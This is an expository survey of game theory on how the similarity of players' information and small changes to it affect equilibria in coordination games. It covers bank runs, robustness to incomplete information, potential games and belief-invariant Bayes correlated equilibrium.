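Suppose that F and G give each player the same chance of each signal in every state. Theorem 2 of the paper has two parts:

1. If F is at least as similar as G in every state, then every cutoff equilibrium under G is also an equilibrium under F, in every game of the class.
2. The converse holds if the players' posteriors, meaning their beliefs about the state after each signal, are affinely independent.

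Affine independence means that no posterior is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. With three signals and three states, this requires that the three posteriors not lie on one line. With only two states, the condition fails whenever there are three or more signals.

The proof of the first part starts from a cutoff equilibrium under G and replaces G with F. Players' beliefs about the state do not change, so their incentives can change only through the number of others they expect to act. Each player now expects at least as many others to be on their side of the cutoff as under G. Players above the cutoff therefore have at least as much reason to act, and players below it have at least as much reason not to, so every player's equilibrium action is still a best reply.

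For the converse, suppose that F is not more similar. In some state, a player with some signal s must then think it less likely under F than under G that another's signal is at least t, where t is no higher than s. (The other case is a mirror image.) Basak and colleagues build a game in which this matters. They let the others' actions count only in that state, and choose α(θ) so that, under G,

- players with signals below t don't act, even if everyone else does;
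- players with signal s are exactly indifferent if everyone with a signal of at least t acts;
- players with any other signal of at least t strictly prefer to act.

Acting at signals t and above is then an equilibrium under G. Under F, a player with signal s expects fewer others to act and strictly prefers not to act, so the equilibrium fails. The construction needs affine independence because α depends on the state, not the signal, but must make acting less attractive at s than at every other signal from t upwards, including those below s.

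In games like the bank run, where β is the same in every state, the signals need to become more similar only on average across states. The assumption that h is a straight line matters more, as an example that Basak and colleagues give for another purpose shows. Three players each see good or bad news. Under one distribution, all three see good news with probability 1/4, and otherwise exactly one does. Under a second, with more similar signals, all three see bad news with probability 1/3, all three see good news with probability 1/6, and otherwise exactly two see good news. Moving from the first distribution to the second raises the probability that a player with good news assigns to any one other player having it from 1/2 to 2/3, but lowers the probability that both others have it from 1/2 to 1/3. If acting costs 0.4 and pays 1 only if all three act, the equilibrium in which players act on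 good news exists under the first distribution but not the second. For payoffs of this kind, Basak and colleagues use a still stronger order, which compares the whole distribution of the number of others with similar signals, and prove a corresponding theorem for private-value games.

The result also depends on players wanting to act alike. In congestion games, where acting becomes less attractive as others act, more similar information removes equilibria. In protests, people want enough others to join but would rather stay at home themselves. In *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) find that more similar information helps such groups when success is difficult and hinders them when it is easy.

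### How much slack an equilibrium has

The signals can also become less alike. Starting again from independent signals, we can move probability m out of each of the two cells where both depositors see middle or both see good, and into each of the two cells where one sees middle and the other sees good. A depositor with the middle signal then believes that the other has seen the good signal with probability 0.4 + m/0.4. Whether the large run survives depends on how strongly this depositor preferred to run before the change, which varies with the value of the middle state.

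| Value of the middle state | Loss from staying when m = 0 | Largest m at which the large run survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.60 the depositor is exactly indifferent, as in the game built for the proof, and an arbitrarily small loss of similarity removes the equilibrium. In the other rows the depositor strictly prefers one action, so the equilibrium survives small changes. In the bank game, if no depositor's beliefs about the other's signal in any state change by more than δ, the value of staying changes by at most δ. An equilibrium therefore survives if every depositor prefers his or her action by more than δ. Bergemann and colleagues likewise find that, with a fixed finite list of beliefs, ordinary closeness of probabilities is enough.

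This kind of fragility is much milder than the email game's. With a middle state of 0.60 and m = 0.004, a depositor who runs after a middle signal gives up only 0.01, and the large run remains an approximate equilibrium. In the email game, if the players agree to choose B, one type always has a loss of at least 0.5, however reliable the messages are.

Making signals more alike does not break an equilibrium, however large the change, even if the equilibrium has no slack. This applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. Greater similarity can also strengthen equilibria in strategies that are not cutoffs. In the first section's two-signal example, the margin of the perverse equilibrium would rise from 0.08 to 0.26 if both players always saw the same signal.

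A bank regulator's best policy depends on which equilibrium depositors will play. Less similar information is better if the regulator fears the largest run, because it may rule that run out. But if depositors will settle on the smallest run, more similar information is better, because it may make an even smaller run possible. By this reasoning, Twitter could have made a large run on Silicon Valley Bank possible, but the theorem doesn't imply that it made one inevitable.

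### Similarity and common belief

Basak and colleagues point out that common p-belief is easier to reach when signals are more similar. With two players, greater similarity doesn't change what each player's own signal implies about the state, so the same signals lead a player to believe any given event about the state with probability at least p. But if the signals become more concentrated along the diagonal, a player who receives one of these signals thinks it more likely that the other player has received one too. More signals may therefore lead a player to believe with probability at least p that the other player p-believes the event, and the same argument applies at every higher level of belief.

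In the bank example with independent signals, it is common 0.8-belief that θ is at least 1/2 whenever neither depositor has seen the bad signal. Moving probability 0.05 from each of the cells that pair bad with middle to the cells where both depositors see bad or both see middle raises the belief level from 0.8 to 0.925. The correlated signals in the earlier table lower it from 0.8 to 0.675.

Basak and colleagues make a similar argument for the private-value version of the investment game. If signals in that game become more concentrated along the diagonal, every action that was rationalizable for a type remains so. Making signals more alike in this sense therefore cannot reduce several possible outcomes to one.

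Everything the players know, taken together, has to become more similar, and making each separate piece of news more similar does not guarantee this. Awaya and Krishna (2025), in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, give an example in which two players each receive two pieces of news before deciding whether to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. In the bad state all news is bad, while in the good state each piece is good with probability 0.8. Investing costs c and pays 1 if the state is good and the other player also invests.

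A player who has received one good and one bad piece of news knows that the state is good. If the players' news is independent given the state, this player thinks there is a 96% chance that the other has received at least one piece of good news. If the news is instead correlated between players within each period, so that both get good news with probability 0.72 and both get bad news with probability 0.12, that chance falls to 94%. The player's good news makes the player more confident that the other got good news in the same period, but the bad news makes the player less confident about the other period, and the second effect is larger.

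If c is 0.95 and news is independent, there is an equilibrium in which players invest whenever they know the state is good. If news is correlated, players with no good news don't invest, so players with one good piece don't either. Players with two good pieces think there is only an 81% chance that the other player also has two, so nobody ever invests.

Awaya and Krishna show that this happens more generally when good news is conclusive and there are many periods. The result depends on a player who has received only one piece of good news. When news is more correlated, this player has more reason to think the others have probably had mostly bad news too. As a result, for some values of p, the good state can be common p-belief when the news is less correlated, but never when it is more correlated.

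## Rare payoff changes of any kind

Each case so far changes the players' information in one particular way, but an analyst often cannot tell which kind of change applies. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (published in 1997), ask which equilibria survive whatever information the players have, as long as the payoffs are almost certainly those in the analyst's model.

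In the original game, the payoffs are common knowledge. An ε-elaboration of this game has the same players and actions, and with probability 1 − ε every player has the original payoffs and knows that he or she has them. Otherwise the payoffs can be anything. The players share a common prior, but their types can be correlated in any way, and there can be infinitely many types. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if, for every δ above 0, all elaborations with a small enough ε have an equilibrium in which the probability of each combination of actions is within δ of its probability in the original equilibrium.

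Van Damme and Carlsson tested equilibria against a single kind of noise. This can show that an equilibrium is fragile but not that it is robust, since another kind of noise might remove it. However, the global game leaves only one equilibrium, whereas Kajii and Morris require only that some equilibrium of the nearby game resemble the original. Also, θ is almost never exactly 0.4 in a global game, while it almost always is in an elaboration of the game with θ = 0.4.

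### How far doubt can spread

Kajii and Morris's main positive result uses p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant, for thresholds p₁, p₂ and so on, if each player's action is a best reply whenever he or she thinks the probability that the others will play their parts is at least his or her threshold. In the investment game at θ = 0.4, investing is worth 0.4 minus the probability that the other player stays out, so "both invest" has thresholds of 0.6 and "neither invests" has thresholds of 0.4.

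An equilibrium is robust if its thresholds sum to less than 1. For "neither invests" the sum is 0.8, so it is robust. For "both invest" the sum is 1.2.

The proof depends on the critical path theorem, which connects the probability of an event with the probability that the event is common p-belief. Here common p-belief uses each player's own threshold. Let E be the event that all players have the original payoffs and know their own. If the thresholds sum to less than 1, then

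probability that E is common p-belief ≥ 1 − κ(1 − probability of E),

where κ = (1 − smallest threshold)/(1 − sum of thresholds).

With two thresholds of 0.4, κ is 0.6/0.2 = 3. So if the payoffs are the original ones 99% of the time, then at least 97% of the time it is common 0.4-belief that they are. By the same argument as in Monderer and Samet's theorem, there is an equilibrium in which both players stay out whenever this common belief holds. So whatever information the players have, the game has an equilibrium in which, at least 97% of the time, neither player invests.

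The number 3 comes from adding up how far doubt can spread. Suppose E fails with probability ε. Some types of player 1 may know their own payoffs but believe that player 2's are probably different. If such types give E a probability below 0.4, then the cases inside E in which they occur are less than 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, as likely as the cases outside it. These doubters therefore account for at most 2ε/3 of the probability inside E. Types of player 2 who worry about meeting the doubters can account for at most two thirds of that, and so on. The total is at most

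ε(1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 3ε.

Kajii and Morris use linear programming to prove that no other arrangement of types spreads doubt further.

For "both invest", with thresholds of 0.6, each step can be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as large as the one before. Starting from a probability of 0.001, sixteen steps add up to more than 1, so doubt can reach every state. At thresholds of 0.5, the steps stay the same size, and doubt can still reach every state if there are enough of them.

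Extra players make the condition stricter because each can pass on the others' doubts. With n players who all have threshold p, each step can be (n − 1)p/(1 − p) times as large as the last, and this ratio is below 1 only if np is below 1. A threshold of 0.4, for example, meets the condition with two players (np = 0.8) but not with three (np = 1.2).

The theorem also requires a common prior. Suppose the state is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the payoffs are unusual only at 1 and 2. Player 1 learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains the number, while player 2's pairs are {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. Player 1's prior puts far more weight on odd numbers, and player 2's on even numbers. Under these priors, both players give the unusual payoffs a probability of only 0.002. But once a player learns the pair, they are almost sure that the true number is the lower one. At {2,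 3} player 2 therefore expects unusual payoffs, at {3, 4} player 1 expects player 2 to be at {2, 3}, and the same reasoning applies to each higher pair. As a result, it is never common p-belief that the payoffs are the original ones, even for small values of p.

### Why "both invest" is not robust

Proving that an equilibrium is fragile requires an elaboration that removes it; a threshold sum above 1 is not enough by itself. *Robustness to Incomplete Information* (Oyama, 2023) gives a simple elaboration. With two identical players, chance draws a whole number k ≥ 0 with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ, and a fair coin decides which player sees k and which sees k + 1. A player who sees 0 has payoffs that make staying out dominant, and everyone else has the original payoffs with θ = 0.4.

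A player who sees any number above 0 thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to have seen a lower one. Investing requires 60% confidence that the other will invest, so staying out spreads by contagion from 0 to every number. Neither player ever invests, even though investing together would, with probability 1 − ε, give each of them 0.4.

In other two-player, two-action games with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is likewise the only robust one. If neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other, as when players get 1 for matching on either action and 0 for failing to match, neither is robust, because an elaboration like this one can spread either action.

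Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium, including "both invest", is robust if the number of states in the elaborations has a fixed upper limit, and also if the players' types are independent. With independent types, players learn nothing about each other from their own types, so doubt cannot spread between them. The limit on the number of states helps only if ε, the probability of unusual payoffs, goes to zero while the number of states stays the same. In the investment game, sixteen states are enough to remove "both invest" when ε is 0.001. Kajii and Morris argue that someone who imposes such a limit should also reconsider what counts as a small ε.

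Kajii and Morris accept that real players may sometimes fail to follow such a long chain of reasoning and behave as if the payoffs were common knowledge, but they see no reason to presume this. They suggest that players with limited powers of reasoning might instead play an efficient or otherwise prominent equilibrium if someone has publicly announced the payoffs. Without an announcement, these players might choose an action that is an equilibrium action whatever the details of the situation, if there is one. Under this rule, players in the investment game at θ = 0.4 invest after an announcement and stay out without one.

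### Maximising a potential

The condition on thresholds is of little use in large groups. In the many-player investment game, the payoff from investing is θ − 1 plus the proportion of the others who invest. At θ = 0.4, each player's threshold for "nobody invests" is again 0.4, so the thresholds of ten players sum to 4.

Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (published in 2001), takes a different route. Some games have a potential function, which assigns one number to each combination of actions. Whenever a single player changes action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A combination that maximises the potential must be an equilibrium, since any player who could gain by switching would raise the potential further. The two-player investment game has this potential:

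| | Player 2 invests | Player 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 invests | 2θ − 1 | θ − 1 |
| Player 1 stays out | θ − 1 | 0 |

At θ = 0.4 the four values of the potential are −0.2, −0.6, −0.6 and 0, so "neither invests" maximises it. "Both invest" maximises it only when θ is above 1/2.

Ui proves that if exactly one combination maximises the potential, it is robust. The proof is short. In a nearby game, fix the actions of the types with unusual payoffs and choose everyone else's strategies to make the average potential as high as possible. The result is an equilibrium, because any profitable deviation would have raised the average. Let G₁ be the highest value of the potential, G₂ the second highest and G₀ the lowest. If all ordinary types played the maximising combination, the average would be at least (1 − ε)G₁ + εG₀, and the equilibrium must do at least as well. But if the players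 choose the maximising combination with probability π, the average is at most πG₁ + (1 − π)G₂. Therefore

π ≥ 1 − ε(G₁ − G₀)/(G₁ − G₂).

In the two-player investment game at θ = 0.4, the fraction is 0.6/0.2 = 3, the same number as in the critical path theorem.

The method also works for the game with ten players. With N players, the potential is 0 if nobody invests and N(θ − 1/2) if everyone does. If only some players invest, it is below the larger of these two values, so at θ = 0.4 "nobody invests" is the unique maximiser. With ten players, this outcome has probability at least 1 − 3.3ε in some equilibrium. The potential also explains why the uniform rule works here. If the players switch to investing one after another, the total change in the potential is the sum of what each gains at the moment of switching. The average gain is therefore what a player would expect if every number of earlier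 investors were equally likely.

Ui's theorem covers only elaborations in which every type with unusual payoffs has a strictly dominant action, a slightly narrower class than Kajii and Morris's. Ui left open whether this difference matters. According to Morris and Ui, Satoru Takahashi showed in 2020 that the two versions of robustness differ, although Kym Pram had shown in 2019 that they coincide if the players in nearby games can also use correlated strategies. The difference does not matter for the investment game, because Morris and Ui proved in 2005 that the potential maximiser of a supermodular game is robust to all elaborations.

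### Why common payoffs help

Suppose that two players always receive the same payoff, which depends on their actions as follows.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 2 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 1 |

The common payoff is itself a potential, since any change in one player's payoff is the same change in the common payoff. "Both choose A" uniquely maximises it, so it is robust, and Ui's bound gives it a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. "Both choose B" is not robust. In an elaboration like the one above, but with A dominant for a player who sees 0, every other type thinks the other player is at least 50% likely to choose A. A is then worth at least 1 and B at most 0.5, so nobody chooses B.

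In this game the thresholds for A are 1/3 each, so Kajii and Morris's condition would have been enough. It fails if ten players get 2 when all choose A, 1 when all choose B and 0 otherwise, because the thresholds then sum to more than 3. Ui's bound is still 1 − 2ε. Even with two players, the potential can settle cases that thresholds cannot, as in Ui's own example:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
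| **a** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **c** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Here (a, a) is the best of three strict equilibria. A player who is less than 60% sure that the other will choose a may prefer another action, so the two players' thresholds sum to 1.2. The thresholds for the other two equilibria also sum to more than 1. But (a, a) alone maximises the common payoff, so it occurs with probability at least 1 − 4ε.

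The investment game has a common value, but its efficient equilibrium is not robust at θ = 0.4. A common value doesn't make players consider how their actions affect each other's payoffs. When one player is already investing and the other joins, the second player gains θ and the first player's payoff rises by 1. The potential includes only the second player's gain, because the first player's benefit doesn't affect either player's incentive to switch.

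Now suppose the two players agree to split all gains and losses equally. If both invest, each still gets θ, but if only one invests, each now bears half the loss.

| θ = 0.4 | Each player's payoff without sharing | Each player's payoff with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One invests | −0.6 for the investor, 0 for the other | −0.3 |
| Neither invests | 0 | 0 |

With sharing, investing gains 0.7 if the other player invests and loses 0.3 if not, so a player needs only 30% confidence that the other will invest. "Both invest" is now robust, and "neither invests" is not. The same is true for every θ between 0 and 1. Sharing changes the payoffs only when one player invests and the other doesn't, and it doesn't change what the players know about θ.

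All this assumes that the original payoffs are common knowledge. That assumption fails in Morris and Ui's common-payoff game, which has no robust Bayes Nash equilibrium.

### A game with no robust equilibrium

Other kinds of games besides the exactly balanced one above also have no robust equilibrium. Kajii and Morris's main example is a three-player version of matching pennies. Each player chooses heads, tails or a safe action that always gives a payoff of 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 for differing from one particular opponent, −1 for matching that opponent, and 0 if the opponent plays safe. Player 1 wants to differ from player 3, player 2 from player 1, and player 3 from player 2.

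The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. It is strict, since anyone who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1/4. But a player should choose tails if the probability they assign to the relevant opponent choosing heads is above 5/8, and heads if the probability they assign to tails is above 5/8.

In Kajii and Morris's elaboration, the state is a whole number, each player learns only which group of about three neighbouring numbers contains it, and the players' groups overlap. At the lowest numbers, tails is dominant for player 2 and heads is dominant for player 3. In player 1's lowest group, player 1 thinks it at least 2/3 likely that player 3 will choose heads, and so chooses tails. In the next group, player 2 thinks it at least 2/3 likely that player 1 will choose tails, and so chooses heads. The same reasoning extends to every higher group, so nobody plays safe in any state,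 however rare the unusual payoffs are.

Each player differs from the relevant opponent about two thirds of the time and so earns about 1/3, which is more than in the Nash equilibrium. The players do better because the state correlates their choices, so they avoid the outcomes in which all three choose the same side of the coin.

This behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which a random device privately recommends an action to each player and everyone does best by following the recommendation. Kajii and Morris prove that behaviour in elaborations approaches the set of correlated equilibria as ε goes to zero, so if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust. Ordinary two-player matching pennies is such a game. The definition of robustness compares only average behaviour, so the game's equilibrium is robust even though every type chooses heads or tails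 with certainty in some elaborations. Coordination games with several strict equilibria have more than one correlated equilibrium, so this result does not apply to them.

In the elaboration of the three-player example, every type prefers its action by at least 1/12, so the conclusion still holds if the payoffs are slightly different, and allowing approximate equilibria does not restore the safe action.

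### Monotone potentials

Daisuke Oyama and Satoru Takahashi almost completely determined which equilibria are robust in supermodular games with two actions. Their theorem uses a looser kind of potential because most coordination games have no exact potential.

Take the equilibrium in which nobody acts. A function v, which assigns a number to each possible set of acting players, is a monotone potential for this equilibrium if it is highest when nobody acts and if, for every player i and every set S of others who act,

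λᵢ × (i's gain from acting when S acts) ≤ v(S and i) − v(S).

Each λᵢ is a positive weight. So v can overstate the players' incentives to act but cannot understate them, and v must still be highest when nobody acts.

The weights make players with different payoffs comparable. In the earlier asymmetric investment game, player 2 gets θ − 0.6 rather than θ − 1 from investing alone. With weights of 0.6 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, v is 0 when neither invests and 0.6(θ − 1) + θ when both do. The value when both invest is negative if θ is below 0.375, the same cutoff as in the global game.

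*Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) proves that an equilibrium of a generic binary-action supermodular game is robust if and only if it maximises a monotone potential. "Generic" excludes games with exact ties. One half of the proof generalises the critical path theorem and gives a bound of the same form. In the games Kajii and Morris considered, this bound reduces to their κ.

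The other half builds a damaging elaboration whenever there is no monotone potential. Oyama (2023), in *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, explains the construction. Some players are drawn in a random order and act one after another, knowing that they are in the order but not their place in it. If some way of drawing the order gives everyone in it a positive expected gain from acting when only those earlier in the order have acted, then "nobody acts" is not robust. In the elaboration, a whole number, usually large, is drawn at random, and each player's signal is that number plus the player's place in the order. Acting is dominant for players with the lowest signals. All others are unsure of their place, expect those earlier in the order to act, and so act too. Apart from ties, either such a way of drawing the order exists or a monotone potential does.

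Both strict equilibria can fail the test, as in this made-up coordination game. Three players sit in a ring. Investing costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the player on one's left also invests, so "all invest" and "nobody invests" are both strict equilibria. Suppose a randomly drawn player moves first and each later player follows the neighbour on his or her left. Investing can spread to everyone, because a player who does not know who started is 2/3 sure that this neighbour has already invested, and the expected payoff from investing is 2/3 − 0.5 ≈ 0.17. Staying out can spread in the same order, because a player is then 2/3 sure that the neighbour has stayed out, and the expected payoff from investing is 1/3 − 0.5 ≈ −0.17.

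One elaboration leaves only "all invest" and another leaves only "nobody invests", so no behaviour is close to an equilibrium in both. The same happens for any cost between 1/3 and 2/3. Below 1/3 "all invest" is robust, and above 2/3 "nobody invests" is. A coordination game with three players can lack a robust equilibrium over a wide range of payoffs, whereas one with two players and two actions lacks one only when there is a tie.

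Oyama and Takahashi (2024) later extended the theorem to games with ties, but only for equilibria in which all players take the higher action or all take the lower one. When some players take the higher action and others the lower one, a tie can leave an equilibrium robust even though it maximises no monotone potential.

### When players are unsure of their own payoffs

Kajii and Morris assume that players almost always know their own payoffs exactly. This assumption suits private values better than common values. *Strict robustness to incomplete information* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2023) therefore enlarges the class of nearby games. With probability at least 1 − ε, each player must now expect their payoffs to differ from the original ones by no more than η. An equilibrium is strictly robust if it survives all such changes when both ε and η are small.

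"Neither invests" at θ = 0.4 passes this stricter test. If players sometimes estimate θ at 0.41, their thresholds for staying out rise to 0.41, and the sum is still only 0.82. The two tests give different results in games with ties. If all payoffs are always 0, every combination of independent choices is robust in Kajii and Morris's sense, because players who know that nothing is at stake can do anything in equilibrium. None is strictly robust, since even a tiny bonus for one action would make everyone choose it.

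Allowing tiny bonuses also simplifies the theory. Morris and colleagues prove that in every two-action supermodular game, with or without ties, an equilibrium is strictly robust exactly when it maximises a strict version of the monotone potential. For games with more actions, they prove only that such a maximiser is strictly robust if the game or the potential is supermodular.

Their interest in the stricter test came from a problem in information design. An adversary wants to prove the analyst wrong and can choose what the players learn, but can change the payoffs only rarely or slightly. An equilibrium is strictly robust if the adversary cannot design information that keeps every equilibrium of the resulting game away from it. The adversary would have no reason to tell the players their exact payoffs.

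In a 2025 addendum to *Strict Robustness to Incomplete Information*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi acknowledge that Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux proposed a similar test in 2007. In the 2007 test, players must be certain that their payoffs are within η of the original ones, whereas the 2023 test requires this only on average. A player who thinks that θ is 0.4 with probability 99% and 1.4 with probability 1% expects a difference of only 0.01, but cannot rule out a difference of 1. Oury and Tercieux's test therefore considers fewer nearby games and is, if anything, easier to pass.

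The addendum proves that the two tests agree in all two-action supermodular games. With more than two actions, they agree if the nearby games are also required to be supermodular. Whether they agree without that restriction is an open question.

The addendum also describes what an analyst can predict when no single equilibrium is strictly robust. By Oury and Tercieux's theorem, every supermodular game has at least one combination of actions that is almost the only equilibrium behaviour in some nearby game. If several combinations have this property, any prediction that holds in all supermodular nearby games must include all of them. In the ring of three players, the prediction must include "all invest", "nobody invests" and every random mixture of the two.

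## A common-payoff game in which no Bayes Nash equilibrium is robust

Kajii and Morris start from a game whose payoffs are common knowledge. In most common-value games, however, the players are already unsure of the state, so the analyst must describe their beliefs and may get them slightly wrong. Morris and Ui extend the robustness test to such games, and their main example is the common-payoff game with no robust Bayes Nash equilibrium.

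### The example

Two players each choose α or β. The state is θ₁ or θ₂, with equal probability. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | Same action | Different actions |
|---|---|---|
| State θ₁ | 1 | 0 |
| State θ₂ | 0 | 1 |

Neither player has any private information, so each has only one type. Any pair of actions succeeds in exactly one of the two states, so each player's expected payoff is 1/2 whatever they both do. Every combination of strategies is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium. Watching the same coin toss before choosing would not help, because the players could use it to match each other but not to learn whether they should match.

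In the nearby game, chance draws a whole number n ≥ 0 with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. The state is θ₁ if n is odd and θ₂ if n is even and positive. If n is 0, the state is θ₀, a new state in which α is dominant for player 1 and player 2 wants to choose a different action from player 1. Player 1 learns which of the groups {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains n. Player 2 learns which of the groups {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on contains n.

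With ε = 0.01, the state is θ₀ 1% of the time, θ₁ 49.75% of the time and θ₂ 49.25% of the time. A player who knows that n is one of two numbers gives the lower one a probability of 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.5025. This is only slightly more than one half, but it is enough for the following elimination.

1. Player 1 at {0} chooses α, which is dominant.
2. Player 2 at {0, 1} thinks 0 is likelier. At 0, player 1 chooses α and player 2 wants to differ. So β succeeds with probability at least 0.5025, whatever player 1 does at 1, and α succeeds with probability at most 0.4975. Player 2 chooses β.
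3. Player 1 at {1, 2} thinks 1 is likelier. There the state is θ₁, which rewards matching, and player 2 chooses β. Player 1 chooses β.
4. Player 2 at {2, 3} thinks 2 is likelier. There the state is θ₂, which rewards differing, and player 1 chooses β. Player 2 chooses α.

By the same reasoning, player 1 chooses α at {3, 4} and player 2 chooses β at {4, 5}. The pattern then repeats.

| n | State | Player 1 | Player 2 |
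|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ₀ | α | β |
| 1 | θ₁ | β | β |
| 2 | θ₂ | β | α |
| 3 | θ₁ | α | α |
| 4 | θ₂ | α | β |
| 5 | θ₁ | β | β |

At each step, the player aims only to succeed at the lower number, but the resulting actions also succeed at the higher one. The players match whenever the state is θ₁ and differ whenever it is θ₂, so each earns 1 in both original states, which together occur 99% of the time. In any equilibrium of the original game, the players succeed at most half the time.

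The difference lies in how the players' actions relate to the state. As ε goes to zero, each of the four combinations of actions occurs a quarter of the time, just as if each player were tossing a fair coin. But (α, α) and (β, β) now occur only in θ₁, and the other two only in θ₂. Morris and Ui therefore compare equilibria by the joint distribution of actions and states.

### How uninformative types help players coordinate

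The players in the nearby game know almost nothing about the state. Player 1 assigns θ₁ a probability of 0.5025 at {1, 2} and at every later pair. The types {101, 102} and {103, 104} differ only in their distance from θ₀, so they have the same higher-order beliefs up to about the hundredth order, yet one chooses β and the other α.

Together, the two players' types determine the state. If player 1's type is {101, 102}, then n is 101 when player 2's type is {100, 101} and 102 when it is {102, 103}.

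Ely and Pęski (2006), in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, give a simpler version of this effect. Each player's type is +1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of the other's. The state is the product of the two types, so it is +1 when the types are equal and −1 when they differ. A player's own type gives no information about the state, and it is common knowledge that both states are equally likely. The players' beliefs at every order are therefore the same as if each had only one type. But suppose the players succeed by choosing the same action in state +1 and different actions in state −1. They always succeed if each chooses α when their type is +1 and β when it is −1.

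Game theorists call types "redundant" if the types have identical beliefs of every order about the state. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007) point out in *Interim correlated rationalizability* that such types can still serve as a correlating device, so they are actually redundant only if correlation does not affect play.

Ely and Pęski's game shows the same effect without the ties in Morris and Ui's example, where players are indifferent among all their actions. It adds a safe action worth 0 and gives a failed attempt to coordinate a payoff of −10. With one type each, players who avoid the safe action can expect at most (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, so both play safe. With the redundant types, they also have an equilibrium in which they always succeed and earn 1. Both playing safe remains an equilibrium, however, and Morris and Ui's elimination would not remove it, because a 50.25% chance of success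 is far too low when failure yields −10.

Imperfect correlation can be enough. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, player 1 can take a certain 0.6 or make a bet that pays 1 if player 2's action matches the state. If player 2 has one type and knows nothing about the state, the bet is worth 0.5. With redundant types that are suitably but imperfectly correlated with the state, player 2's action can match it two thirds of the time, which makes the bet worth 0.67.

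Assuming that different types always have different beliefs does not exclude such devices. Bergemann and colleagues observe that slightly changing the players' beliefs about the state is enough to build any correlating device into an information structure without redundant types. In Ely and Pęski's example, suppose that both types are +1 with probability 0.26, both are −1 with probability 0.24, and each mixed case has probability 0.25. A player of type +1 then believes the state is +1 with probability 51%, while a player of type −1 believes it is +1 with probability 49%. The types are no longer redundant, but together they still determine the state.

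If we give Morris and Ui's players these types, with θ₁ as state +1, "both always choose α" is no longer an equilibrium, because a player of type −1 would rather choose β. "Both toss coins" is still an equilibrium, since all actions do equally well against a coin toss. In Morris and Ui's nearby game, a chain of reasoning that starts from a type with a dominant action rules out this equilibrium as well.

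### Belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium

Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, shows that any description of the players' information splits into a unique model without redundant types and a correlating device that gives no individual player any information about the state or the other players' types. An analyst may have a good idea of the model but no idea of the correlating device.

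Morris and Ui's equilibrium concept covers every device of this kind. A mediator who knows the state θ and all the types t privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator's rule σ(a | t, θ) is the probability of recommending the combination of actions a, and it has to satisfy two conditions.

The rule is belief-invariant if the probability that player i hears the recommendation aᵢ depends only on player i's own type:

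Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) = σᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) for all t₋ᵢ and θ,

where the subscript −i stands for everyone except i, and the sum is over a₋ᵢ. A recommendation then tells a player nothing new about the state or the others' types, although it may tell the player something about the others' actions.

The rule is obedient if no player can gain by disobeying. For every type tᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative bᵢ,

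Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | t, θ) π(t, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where π is the common prior, uᵢ is player i's payoff, and the sum is over a₋ᵢ, t₋ᵢ and θ. A rule that satisfies both conditions is a belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium. A Bayes Nash equilibrium is the special case in which, given their types, the players choose independently of each other and of the state.

In the example, the mediator can toss a coin. In θ₁, the mediator uses the toss to choose whether to recommend α to both players or β to both. In θ₂, the mediator uses it to choose which player to recommend α to and recommends β to the other. Each player hears α half the time in either state, so a player's own recommendation reveals nothing about the state, and the players always earn 1 if both obey. Suppose the mediator instead always recommended α to player 1, and recommended α to player 2 in θ₁ and β in θ₂.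 The players would again earn 1, but player 2 would learn the state, so the rule would not be belief-invariant.

Liu also shows that for a game without redundant types, these equilibria produce exactly the outcomes that Bayes Nash equilibria produce across all games with the same beliefs about the state at every order. The mediator is therefore only a convenient way to describe what players might do if they had redundant types the analyst could not see.

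### What counts as robust

Morris and Ui allow a nearby game to have any number of types in place of each original type. It is an ε-elaboration if it meets these requirements:

- With probability at least 1 − ε, every player is certain of having his or her original payoff function, which may still depend on the unknown state.
- Each new type corresponds to an original type, and the joint distribution of states and corresponding types is within ε of the original.
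- For each player, with probability at least 1 − ε, the player's beliefs about the state and the others' corresponding types are within ε of those of the original type.

If the original game has complete information, the last two requirements add little to Kajii and Morris's definition. For example, one of their elaborations with ε = 0.0001 meets all three requirements with ε = 0.01.

A belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium is robust if every ε-elaboration with small enough ε has a belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium with almost the same joint distribution of actions, original types and states. No Bayes Nash equilibrium of the example is robust in this sense. In the nearby game described above, a mediator's recommendation does not change a player's beliefs about n, so the elimination proceeds as before and the outcome in the table remains the only possible one.

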